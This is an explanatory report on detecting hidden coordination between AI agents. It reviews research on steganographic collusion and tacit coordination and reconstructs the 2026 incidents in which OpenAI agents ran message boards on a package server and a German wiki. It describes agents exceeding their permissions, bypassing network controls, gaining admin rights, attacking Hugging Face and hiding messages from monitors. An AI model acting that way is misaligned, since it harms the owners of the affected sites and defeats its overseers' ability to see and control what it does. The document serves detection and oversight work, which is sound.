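# Detecting hidden coordination between AI agents: the people, methods and tools organisations need

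## What hidden coordination is and how it escapes ordinary monitoring

Hidden coordination between AI agents occurs when agents adjust their behaviour to one another in ways that the people responsible for them have not authorised and do not see. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools to open files, run code, send messages or place orders, and choosing each step based on the result of the last. Each run counts as a separate agent, so a company that starts the same model four hundred times has four hundred agents. Agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources observes in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that agents with unrelated tasks will interact incidentally once they run in the same operating environment.

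Organisations want much of the coordination between their agents. A company that splits a software project among ten agents needs them to divide the work, hand over results and stay out of one another's files. Even unauthorised coordination can be harmless, as when two agents leave each other notes to avoid editing the same document at once. Collusion is the narrower and worse case, in which agents coordinate towards an aim that conflicts with the aims of those they work for, or with rules that bind them. The line between harmless coordination and collusion is hard to draw in practice, so an organisation has to detect coordination first and then judge it. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion in simulated markets, lists drawing this line among the field's open problems.

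In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a multi-agent system can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; in conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate; in collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to. Seven risk factors can contribute to any of these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures in training and deployment, destabilising feedback, problems of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge at the group level, and security weaknesses specific to systems of many interacting agents. Their definition of collusion does not require intent, which they consider hard to ascribe to simpler systems. Investigators can therefore establish that agents worked together against the rules without first determining the agents' intent.

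Ordinary monitoring consists of three checks. First, a reviewer or a second model reads the agent's transcript, a record of its inputs, outputs and tool use. If the organisation keeps the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, the transcript includes that too. Second, software checks the agent's outputs against rules, for example that a payment is under the limit, an email contains no customer data, or code passes its tests. Third, security systems raise alerts about networks and accounts, for instance when an account contacts an unknown address or tries to open files outside its permissions.

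Each check covers one agent, one output or one account. In *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes collusion as a population-level phenomenon and warns that oversight designed for individual agents may not scale to large populations of them. Hammond and colleagues recount an experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to get models to produce vulnerable code. Single models did so in under 3% of attempts, but a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them did so in 43% when the experimenters divided the work between them. Because people did the coordinating, the experiment does not show whether agents would arrange such a division themselves, but it does show that finding each model safe on its own is poor evidence that the pair is safe.

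### Messages in a place nobody watches

Agents that can write to the same place can leave messages for each other there. When they do this in a place or service that nobody provided for messaging, they have an unsanctioned channel.

Suppose a firm has one agent submit invoices and another approve them, so that neither can push a bad payment through alone. Both can write to a folder for temporary files. The approving agent saves a file there that mentions the amount above which it must refer an invoice to a person. The submitting agent reads the file and starts splitting large invoices into parts just below that amount. The approving agent's transcript shows that it saved a working file and approved forty invoices within its limit, and the submitting agent's shows that it read a file and submitted forty invoices. Every invoice satisfies the rule and both accounts stay within their permissions,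 so the security system raises no alert. To detect the scheme, someone would have to compare the two transcripts and ask about the file.

This route requires little more than a shared place and a reason to use it, and agents have already used it outside the laboratory. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Despite Instructions* that in the 2026 incident in which agents run by the developer OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, agents on separate tasks turned shared infrastructure into an unauthorised message board.

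Closing the gap requires monitoring more than conversation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the full study that Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian department, recommends monitoring every kind of agent output, including running code, the data attached to files and the timing of actions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes monitoring communication (messages, tool-call arguments, writes to memory) from monitoring behaviour (prices, bids, allocations, use of resources). In the invoice case, monitoring behaviour could succeed where monitoring communication fails, because forty invoices just under a threshold look odd even to an accountant who doesn't know about the folder.

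### Messages hidden in watched text

A bank keeps its merger advisers apart from its traders. Each side has an AI agent, and the two are allowed to exchange notes about meeting times while a monitor reads every note. If the advisers' agent words its notes differently when a deal is close, and the traders' agent has learned to recognise the difference, confidential information reaches the traders' side even though every note is accurate and the monitor approves it. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text or data is called steganography.

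Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, gave the first formal account of how language models might collude by this means. Part of it is a short argument about incentives. Write an agent's objective as *J* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is its main goal, such as the value of a portfolio, and *h* stands for the conditions on how it may pursue that goal, such as a ban on fraud. Collusion raises *g* by the same amount whether it is open or secret. Overseers punish only the collusion they catch, so *h* falls under open collusion and stays where it was under secret collusion. Hence

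$$J_{\text{secret}} - J_{\text{regular}} = g_{\text{collusion}} - g_{\text{regular}} > 0$$

$$J_{\text{secret}} - J_{\text{open}} = h_{\text{regular}} - h_{\text{open}} > 0$$

and secret collusion scores highest of the three. Nothing here depends on an agent that wants to deceive; a badly specified objective is enough. (Motwani and colleagues also rank regular conduct above open collusion, but that follows only if the penalty exceeds the gain.) The argument does assume that overseers never catch the secret kind. If they catch it with probability *p*, it pays only while the gain exceeds *p* times the penalty, so even an imperfect detector can change the calculation, provided that a penalty really follows.

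The models of the time were not very good at passing hidden messages. In a group experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one model had to get a hidden message to another past an equally capable overseer. GPT-4 succeeded about 26% of the time, and Hammond and colleagues give 18% for GPT-3.5, 16% for Mixtral 8x7B and no success for GPT-2. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk for the moment, but they called for continuous testing because GPT-4 was such a steep improvement. In the same year, Mathew and colleagues showed that training incentives can produce simple hidden messaging when reinforcement learning (training by reward) runs against a monitor, according to *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026).

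Recent results are less reassuring than those from 2024. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) gave one copy of a model two words, told it which was the target, and had it describe both. A second copy, with no access to the first one's context, had to name the target from the descriptions. They tested each pair twice, swapping the target, and counted a success only if the second copy was right both times, so guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. When the sender had to avoid signals that an uninformed reader would notice, six of the seven models succeeded on 64% of pairs or fewer, and two of them did worse than chance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on about 92%. However, the screening model was small and looked only for obvious signals. The instructions also asked for signalling, so the game measures whether models can signal covertly, not whether they are inclined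 to. Dineen and colleagues tested something closer to the bank's problem. They found that some 2026 models passed on a confidential finding, against instructions, in messages that a monitor had approved one by one, while others stayed near chance.

AI models learn to hide a message much more easily than they learn to hide reasoning. Schulz and colleagues trained a model either to conceal given values in an ordinary answer or to work through a problem inside text that appeared to be about something else. The model learned to conceal values almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. When it had to hide its reasoning, it still recorded only 69% of its intermediate results correctly after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. However, on one repetitive task full of arbitrary choices, models did learn hidden reasoning under every training method in the study. Nobody has yet observed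 such reasoning in a production model.

This is moderately good news for monitoring. An agent that needs to reason at length about a scheme will probably still do so legibly, so a reviewer who has the chain of thought may find the plan even when the messages look innocent. The developers who train the models can damage this evidence. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that penalising certain wording in a model's chain of thought during training led the model to encode the same reasoning in another form. Schulz and colleagues interpret the result more cautiously, as showing that the model avoided the flagged words but its reasoning stayed legible.

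### No message at all

Suppose four agents, one for each depot of a delivery company, bid against one another every morning for loading slots. All four always bid exactly the minimum the company allows, so the company assigns the slots by lottery. Every bid is valid, and every transcript contains a sensible remark about keeping costs down. The agents send each other no messages, so a search for them would find nothing. Yet any agent could have guaranteed itself a slot by bidding slightly more. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the same pattern in prices, where agents of competing sellers match each other's increases without communicating.

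Tacit coordination occurs when agents match their behaviour without exchanging messages. It can come from shared incentives, watching what the others do, or a choice so obvious that each agent expects the rest to make it. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point. For example, if two players win a prize only by naming the same number between 1 and 100, random guesses would match 1% of the time, but people often do well because they settle on 1, 50 or 100. Language models can do something similar. Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose the same random integer as a copy of itself about half the time.

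The largest test so far is by Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, who put to more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The questions came with one of three instructions: simply pick an answer, guess what another participant would pick, or try to coordinate on the same answer. The measure was the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer:

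$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of participants and *m_j* the number who chose option *j*. If ten agents choose among four suppliers, seven take the same one and the other three take one each, the index is 42/90, or about 0.47, against 0.25 for agents that choose at random.

Models often matched each other's answers at least as well as people did, though people were clearly ahead on the Nottingham questions when the task was to guess or coordinate. More reasoning did not help the models. The most useful result for an investigator is that the models had their clearest lead over people when they were simply told to pick an answer and not asked to match.

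Those matches are only similarities. Two decisions can match because of a common cause, as Hammond and colleagues point out. Agents that run on the same model have a very large common cause in their training. An agent is coordinating if it would have acted differently had it expected or observed something else from the others. The four depots' agents are coordinating if each bids the minimum because it expects the other three to do so, but not if each does it only because its instructions tell it to spend as little as possible. The bids are identical in both cases, but the chain of thought may show the reason for them, and so may an experiment in which a tester makes one agent bid higher and watches whether the rest respond.

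Any such judgement needs an independence baseline, an estimate of how the agents would behave together if none of them coordinated. For copies of one model, random choice is the wrong baseline because it makes their ordinary resemblance look like coordination. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family match more than mixed groups do, and Shirnin and Kudelya found that hidden signals also pass more easily within a family. A company that runs one model everywhere therefore makes both kinds of coordination easier, but also makes it more plausible that matching behaviour is innocent.

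Similarity between agents can do harm even without coordination, for example when three reviewing agents share a blind spot and all approve the same faulty contract. The remedy is to mix models, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggests for shared blind spots, rather than waste time searching for a secret channel.

### The four parts of institutional capacity

Institutional capacity here means an organisation's ability to recognise hidden coordination and respond to it. It consists of records, methods, skilled people and authority to act.

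Records have to cover the places agents share as well as each agent's own transcript. Nobody can reconstruct the invoice scheme without a record of the temporary folder that includes times and account names. Methods are the tests that turn records into evidence about a group, such as comparing the agents' joint behaviour with what would be expected if they acted independently, examining messages as a series, or reading a model's internal computations where the organisation has access to them. These methods are far from mature. The Cooperative AI Foundation still lists collusion detection and tools for tracing failures to particular agents among the work it would like to fund.

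The same pattern can come from a channel, a shared incentive or a shared training history, so organisations need people who know the models and the business well enough to tell these apart. Someone also needs the authority to stop agents, preserve evidence and demand records from other departments before the case is proven. An organisation that deploys every agent in a system can inspect and halt all of them, but once suppliers' or customers' agents take part, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources stresses, no single organisation's controls reach them all. Even inside one company, the deployer, which runs the agents, may depend on an outside developer to grant access to the chain of thought or the model's internals.

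## What OpenAI noticed and missed in 2026

Twice in 2026, large numbers of OpenAI's own agents passed messages through channels the company had not approved. One was a message board on an internal server, and the agents that used it later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen an agent using the board more than six weeks before the break-in. The other channel was a German-language wiki that its human users had almost abandoned.

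An organisation can miss coordination like this because the agents leave traces only in a log that triggers no alarm and that nobody reads. It can also receive a signal and mistake it for something else. Or someone can understand the signal, but the warning never reaches the people who could act on it. A better detector would not fix that last problem, so it matters which of these failures happened and when.

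### The board in the package server

OpenAI trains and tests many agents in environments without free access to the internet. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's server for software packages. Agents in separate runs logged in with the same credentials, so any agent could leave a file where any other could find it.

Agents wrote the first file there on 20 April, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The first message came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note asking for an upload. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and write their own. The shared credentials let them write files, so they did not have to break into anything.

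By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to help reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw both an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team concluded from this or whom it told. The board stayed open, and on 26 June agents used it to share a technique for bypassing the network controls. Later that day, they gained administrator rights over the server.

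On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed, and raised an alert. Responders traced the sweep to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also worked out that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

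OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. One likely reason is that a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so once they had traced the port sweep to ExploitGym, they may have thought they had a full explanation. But a hacking test gave no reason to expect a message board. OpenAI gives its models a tool for working together, but these agents had independent tasks and were not using it.

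Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that an intruder had taken control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within hours. OpenAI reported the security flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

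OpenAI responded to the break-in quickly and mostly sensibly, but the responders were repairing a server and did not notice that the agents were cooperating. OpenAI admits that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time", although its on-call staff had traced an alert to the board eight days earlier.

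On 8 July, less than three days after the rebuilt server came online, agents set up a new board. This time they put their messages in folder names instead of inside files, so anyone who searched only file contents would have missed them. They also became better organised, sorting messages by category, addressing one another directly, sharing tools and settling conflicts between their actions.

The delay had probably made this more likely, because the agents that built the second board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was open. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from its training runs, it found that some models had occasionally learned to use improvised channels and that training had reinforced the habit. In one run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such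 as passing data to other agents, rose sharply, so a count of unauthorised messages alone would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI also found that most of the tasks agents discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898) but 93% of those discussed. The agent that left the first note in May was also stuck, on a task unrelated to hacking. An agent with no legitimate way to finish a task has more reason to look for help. Organisations can usually find out which of their tasks never get finished, so monitors could have used this pattern to decide where to look.

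Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, looking for answers to their test. They used the second board to pass credentials and findings from one run to the next. OpenAI reports no alert during those days. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data.

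The first alert that led responders to the problem came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual account activity around the package server. Responders connected it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers, and that day its responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

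That conclusion came 69 days after the first message, about 55 days after the internal team's sighting in late May, and 23 days after the June alert. Plenty of evidence accumulated in the meantime. METR (2026), one of the two research groups OpenAI brought in to examine the agents' behaviour, worked from more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board.

### The German-language wiki

The second case began with an ordinary research exercise in which agents looked up facts on the web over several rounds, usually five. They had plenty of time for the first question, then a long break, and then as little as about a minute for each later question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so being able to read another agent's notes was a huge advantage. The agents apparently had permission to read the web but not to write to it, yet they found a way to write on DseWiki,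 a 25-year-old site for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in ten years.

In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reconstructed how OpenAI agents used a wiki to communicate. The agents first wrote to the wiki on 24 May, posting lists of useful links. On 16 June they began to message one another in large numbers, and they made around 13,000 edits over the next seven days. They shared answers and ways around their restrictions, and tried to predict the next questions. When a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent noticed and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

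The researchers found about 18,000 posts and more than 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves. One agent could use several names, so the number of names is not the number of agents. The researchers had only the posts to study. They acknowledge that the agents' chain of thought, which OpenAI holds, would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives.

They had found the site in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity, according to the Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The posts came quickly and focused heavily on test-like questions, which suggested that AI agents were writing them. Showing whose agents they were took more work, and the evidence for this varies in strength.

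About half the accounts had names that alluded to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anybody can choose a name. Of about 17,000 edits on DseWiki, 98.5% came from the network addresses of Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other companies use. The page requests are stronger evidence, because within minutes of an edit, the tool that OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages usually requested the same page. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from that tool's published addresses in June alone. These requests tie the traffic to OpenAI's models, although a customer could in principle have been running them.

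The researchers on collusion.wiki argue that the agents were not run by an OpenAI customer. They point to the cost of running so many agents for six weeks, and to attempted exploits that the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products would probably have blocked. They also point out that, from 21 June, the wiki received human-like visits from 13 IP addresses that a public registry assigns to OpenAI, and from 42 others with very similar browsing habits. The agents abruptly stopped on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July. The researchers infer that OpenAI employees found the wiki and shut the activity down. Their first version called the addresses "OpenAI-related", while a later one makes the stronger claim that they are employee addresses. The timing makes their inference plausible, but the agents may also have stopped because a training or test run ended.

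Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Seetharaman and Satter that the company could not respond to a report it had not seen. The next day OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own but did not comment on the details, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch*. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the company's statement, which called the wiki incident "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". Misalignment here means that models pursue aims nobody intended.

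It is still unclear when OpenAI learned of the incident. People familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that company officials had known about it weeks before September and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. It also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in the Hugging Face report. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's statement left out what the company had known and when. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not give the date. The date matters because the EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to report serious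 incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concludes from the visits and other evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face. If he is right, the last week of June looks considerably worse for the company, because its staff would have been looking at two agent message boards within two days. Thirty-three of the OpenAI addresses visited the wiki on 26 June, and on 27 June responders traced a security alert to the board in the package server. The researchers think different groups of agents used the two boards, and OpenAI also treats the cases as unrelated. Even so, the existence of a second group of agents passing messages was good evidence that the first was not a fluke.

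The wiki case also weakens a reassuring explanation of the Hugging Face attack, that agents in a hacking test will naturally behave like hackers. The agents in the wiki case had the harmless task of looking up statistics.

### What outsiders have found since

Once the researchers published their data, other people could search for the same agents elsewhere. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing more sites. He had given the data to his own agent and told it to look for the odd names and phrases that the wiki agents reused, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Volunteers in his group say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds are just a handful of posts, and the volunteers have not linked most of the sites to any company.

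In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six sets of investigators. The investigators had matched identical strings of data, similar usernames and the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Von Arx's group counted 23 new sites and a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI counted 18. The reporters could not verify every claim. The counts also miss any agents that wrote differently from the first group, because the investigators searched for known names and phrases.

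OpenAI replied that it was reviewing its agents' activity more widely and had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face case. That does not rule out many smaller cases. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said the company had not contacted him, although DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

In mid-September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, together with six incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes two that involved unauthorised communication between agents. In the first, agents used Artifactory to exchange progress reports and requests for help, and acted on what they read. One agent read that others had concluded the task was impossible, and took this as strong evidence that it was. Such agreement looks like independent confirmation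 to anyone who does not know about the channel. In the second, agents instructed to use only local files uploaded those files to public websites because they could not open one another's.

According to Januschewsky (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said on 5 October that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened servers with millions of requests. He adds that Wikimedia, not OpenAI, discovered the activity. His article, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, is a consultant's blog post and so a weaker source than the news reports.

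Other companies may have this problem too. Outsiders happened to find a public wiki, but they have no way to come across a board in a company's internal package server. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. But a single agent can break into a system, so a break-in alone doesn't show whether agents were secretly coordinating.

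### Which kind of miss it was

The table sorts the main episodes by what went wrong. Its last row depends on the researchers' reading of the visits to the wiki.

| When | What there was to notice | What happened at OpenAI | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May to about 26 May | Agents leave notes on the package server | No known reaction | No signal |
| About 26 May | A team sees board activity and forbidden internet access | The board stays open | Not understood or not escalated |
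| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the board | Staff advise that the run can continue | Understood, not escalated |
| 5 July | An outage exposes the agents' administrator access | Responders rebuild the server; tests resume | Not understood |
| 8 to 19 July | Agents build a second board and attack Hugging Face | No known alert until 19 July | No signal |
| 24 May to 21 June | Agents write on the wiki | No known reaction | No signal |
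| From 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI view the wiki | The agents stop; OpenAI says nothing publicly until September | Understood, not escalated |

"No signal" refers to alarms and does not mean that OpenAI lacked information. The package server stored the agents' messages. OpenAI's own tool requested the wiki's pages hundreds of thousands of times in June, so the company presumably had some record of that traffic. So many requests to a nearly inactive programming site are unusual, but someone has to be checking for unusual destinations to notice them.

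The entry for 27 June is debatable. The responders knew that agents were exchanging messages, but part of the failure may have been that they did not understand what this implied. Even so, staff who saw no reason to stop the run could have reported the board to the leaders who, on 5 July, did not know that it existed.

Stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the attack. The agents rebuilt their board on a new server within days of losing the old one, and they would presumably have done the same after a cancelled run. OpenAI needed someone to recognise that separate runs were cooperating and then check whether they were still cooperating after the rebuild.

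Visits to the wiki began in June, but Reuters' sources say officials learned of the incident only "weeks" before September. Both can be true if employees saw the wiki in June and word reached senior people much later.

OpenAI's incident categories did not help it handle either case. It treated Hugging Face as a security incident and the wiki as misalignment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Security responders look for stolen credentials and software flaws, which is what they found and fixed on 5 July. Misalignment cases are treated as research findings, and nobody routinely contacts the owner of an affected website about those. OpenAI now concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit either category, and it is developing escalation rules that cover unauthorised coordination between agents or runs.

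Somebody at OpenAI first saw the board in use about 14 days after the first message and about 55 days before the link to Hugging Face. OpenAI says the monitor it has since deployed to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but its responders had already traced the board two weeks before the break-in.

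## The records needed to see agents interact

OpenAI's package server stored the agents' messages for weeks, but a stored message does not show who read it or what the reader did next. To show that two agents interacted, an investigator needs an event from each agent's history and something that links the two events, such as a file that one agent wrote and the other opened. Logs that follow one agent at a time rarely contain that link.

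*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that control all their own agents, lists what they can observe. They can log each agent's actions, including tool calls and file changes, and the messages between agents, with times and recipients. They can also keep the agents' memory, plans and written reasoning, and track the state of the environment the agents work in. With access to the model's weights, they can record activations too, though Reid and colleagues considered the methods for interpreting activations underdeveloped.

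An organisation looking for hidden coordination also has to record reads. Many storage systems log changes by default and skip reads, which are far more numerous, so their logs record an agent leaving a message but not another agent picking it up. Listing a folder counts as a read too. OpenAI's agents put their second board in folder names, so another agent could read a message without opening a file.

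Each entry needs the exact time, the identity of the individual run, the model version, and the agent's prompt and tools. Reid and colleagues point out that even rewording a prompt or adding a tool in effect produces a different agent. Anyone who later wants to estimate how the agents would have behaved independently will need these details to restart the same ones.

The record also has to show what each agent was allowed to do when it acted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Australian study of August 2026, gives the example of a purchasing agent with a limit of 20,000 dollars. Its owner lowers the limit to 10,000 while the agent is negotiating, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. An investigator who could see only the current limit would conclude that the agent had ignored it. If the record also showed when the limit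 changed and when the agent last checked it, the investigator would instead suspect a fault in the permission system.

### From a log to a graph

Suppose an insurer runs four agents that share one folder. Agent A sorts claims, B estimates damage, C approves payments and D compiles statistics. One morning the folder's log looks like this:

| Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:05 | D | lists the folder, which is empty |
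| 09:02:11 | A | writes limits.txt, version 1 |
| 09:03:40 | B | reads limits.txt, version 1 |
| 09:05:02 | B | writes batch.txt, version 1 |
| 09:07:30 | C | reads batch.txt, version 1 |
| 09:08:15 | C | writes limits.txt, version 2 |
| 09:09:50 | D | reads limits.txt, version 2 |

An interaction graph maps the routes by which information could have passed between agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second read something the first wrote. The graph for this log has three arrows, from A to B, B to C and C to D.

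Without the version numbers, an investigator could not tell whether D had read A's file or C's replacement. The investigator also needs the times, because information can travel along a chain of arrows only if each agent reads before it writes. If B had written batch.txt at 09:03:00, before it opened A's file, the graph would have the same three arrows, but nothing from A could have reached C through B.

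An arrow shows that information could have passed between two agents, but does not prove that they coordinated. If the insurer designed the handover from B to C, as it may well have, that arrow is expected and an investigator would start with the other two. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that agents hand over work in a fixed form with named fields, partly because this gives the organisation a place to attach its logging. Fixed handovers also make the remaining arrows easier to notice.

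For now, most encounters between agents will probably be unplanned. Gradient Institute talked to marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for the Australian study, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents across parts of the business on purpose. But agents working for different employees can still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. These were conversations with selected firms, not a survey, but they suggest that many organisations have an interaction graph they did not plan.

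The same study describes a case in which a shared file misled a group of agents. In mid-2025, several models were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name implied the list existed, and other agents that found the file took it as proof. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The agents were not hiding anything, but anyone reading their transcripts separately would have found several agents that seemed to agree about the list, while a graph would have shown that their agreement came from one empty file.

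### What happens with 1,200 agents

A group of *n* agents contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs. That is six for the insurer. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* puts the number of agents on OpenAI's board at about 1,200, which makes 719,400 pairs. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about six years of full-time work.

The organisation can avoid comparing pairs of agents by adding files and services to the graph as points and drawing arrows between them and the agents. If all 1,200 agents read and write on one board, this graph has 2,400 arrows, whereas a graph of agents alone could have more than 1.4 million. The board is also much easier to find, because it is a single point connected to every agent. A package server normally has many readers, so it would be suspicious if many agents also wrote to it and read what others had written.

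### How the record breaks

Shared credentials do the most damage to these records. If the insurer's four agents all log in under one account, the log shows that account reading its own files, and the graph shrinks to a single point with no arrows. OpenAI's agents shared credentials like this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends an identifier for every running instance, so that investigators can tell identical copies apart, and a named person responsible for each one. The organisation's systems should assign the identifier, because the agents on the German wiki gave themselves thousands of names. If agents can start other agents, the record should link each new agent to the one that started it. Otherwise, some may keep running unnoticed after somebody stops the agent that started them. According to the study, existing identity technology is mature enough to do all this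 inside one organisation. The extra work is mostly administrative, because somebody has to issue and withdraw a credential for every run, though checking it at each request also takes a little time.

If B's machine records its own times and its clock runs two minutes slow, B appears to read limits.txt at 09:01:40, before A wrote it, and the arrow between them can disappear. To prevent this, the shared folder should stamp and number every event itself, which adds almost no work. Keeping one exact order across dozens of services is harder, because each would have to wait for a common counter. Most organisations would do better to synchronise their clocks and record the margin of error. They should not round the times much, because agents can signal through the timing of their actions. A log that rounds to the nearest second would erase a message carried in pauses of a tenth of a second.

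Parts of the record can also go missing between systems. Organisations that already trace their software will probably start with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records. Tracing software attaches an identifier to a request and passes it to every service that handles the request, so that engineers can link the records later. This works well when one agent calls another, and the Australian study suggests it as a way to build an interaction graph. But if one agent leaves a file and another opens it an hour later, no request passes between them and their traces may have no identifier in common. Engineers then have to link the traces by the file and its version, so the shared service must log both.

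To save storage, many tracing systems keep only a sample of events. That is fine for finding slow software but ruinous for finding links, because every link needs both a write and a read. If a system keeps each event independently with probability *s*, the chance that it keeps a whole chain of *k* links is

$$P(\text{complete chain}) = s^{2k}$$

At a sampling rate of 10%, the logs capture one link in a hundred, and the chance of capturing all three links in the insurer's chain is one in a million. Even a 90% sampling rate would capture the full chain only 53% of the time. An organisation therefore needs complete logs of the places its agents share, though it can sample other activity.

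Some safety measures also destroy evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests cutting or summarising the agents' interaction history to keep groups from talking themselves into a false consensus, and paraphrasing messages between agents to remove many hidden signals. Both measures are sensible, but the organisation should save the original text first, because otherwise it may block a hidden message without ever learning that it existed.

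### Keeping the record long enough, and intact

Organisations should keep records long enough to allow for late discoveries. Sixty-nine days after the first message on the board, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A thirty-day limit would by then have deleted everything from before 20 June, including records of the board's origin and the first sighting by staff. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, covered 26 June to 13 July, so it starts more than six weeks after the first message.

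An organisation can afford to keep records for a long time if it stores the index of events separately from the contents of files and messages. Suppose each of 1,200 agents makes 5,000 reads and writes a day on shared services, and each entry takes up 500 bytes. The index grows by three gigabytes a day, or about 1.1 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Full transcripts at 50 megabytes per agent per day would take up about 22 terabytes a year. The organisation could keep the index for a year or more, delete contents after a few months, and suspend deletion as soon as an alarm goes off. Each index entry should include a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents, so that an investigator could show that two agents had handled identical files even after the files were deleted.

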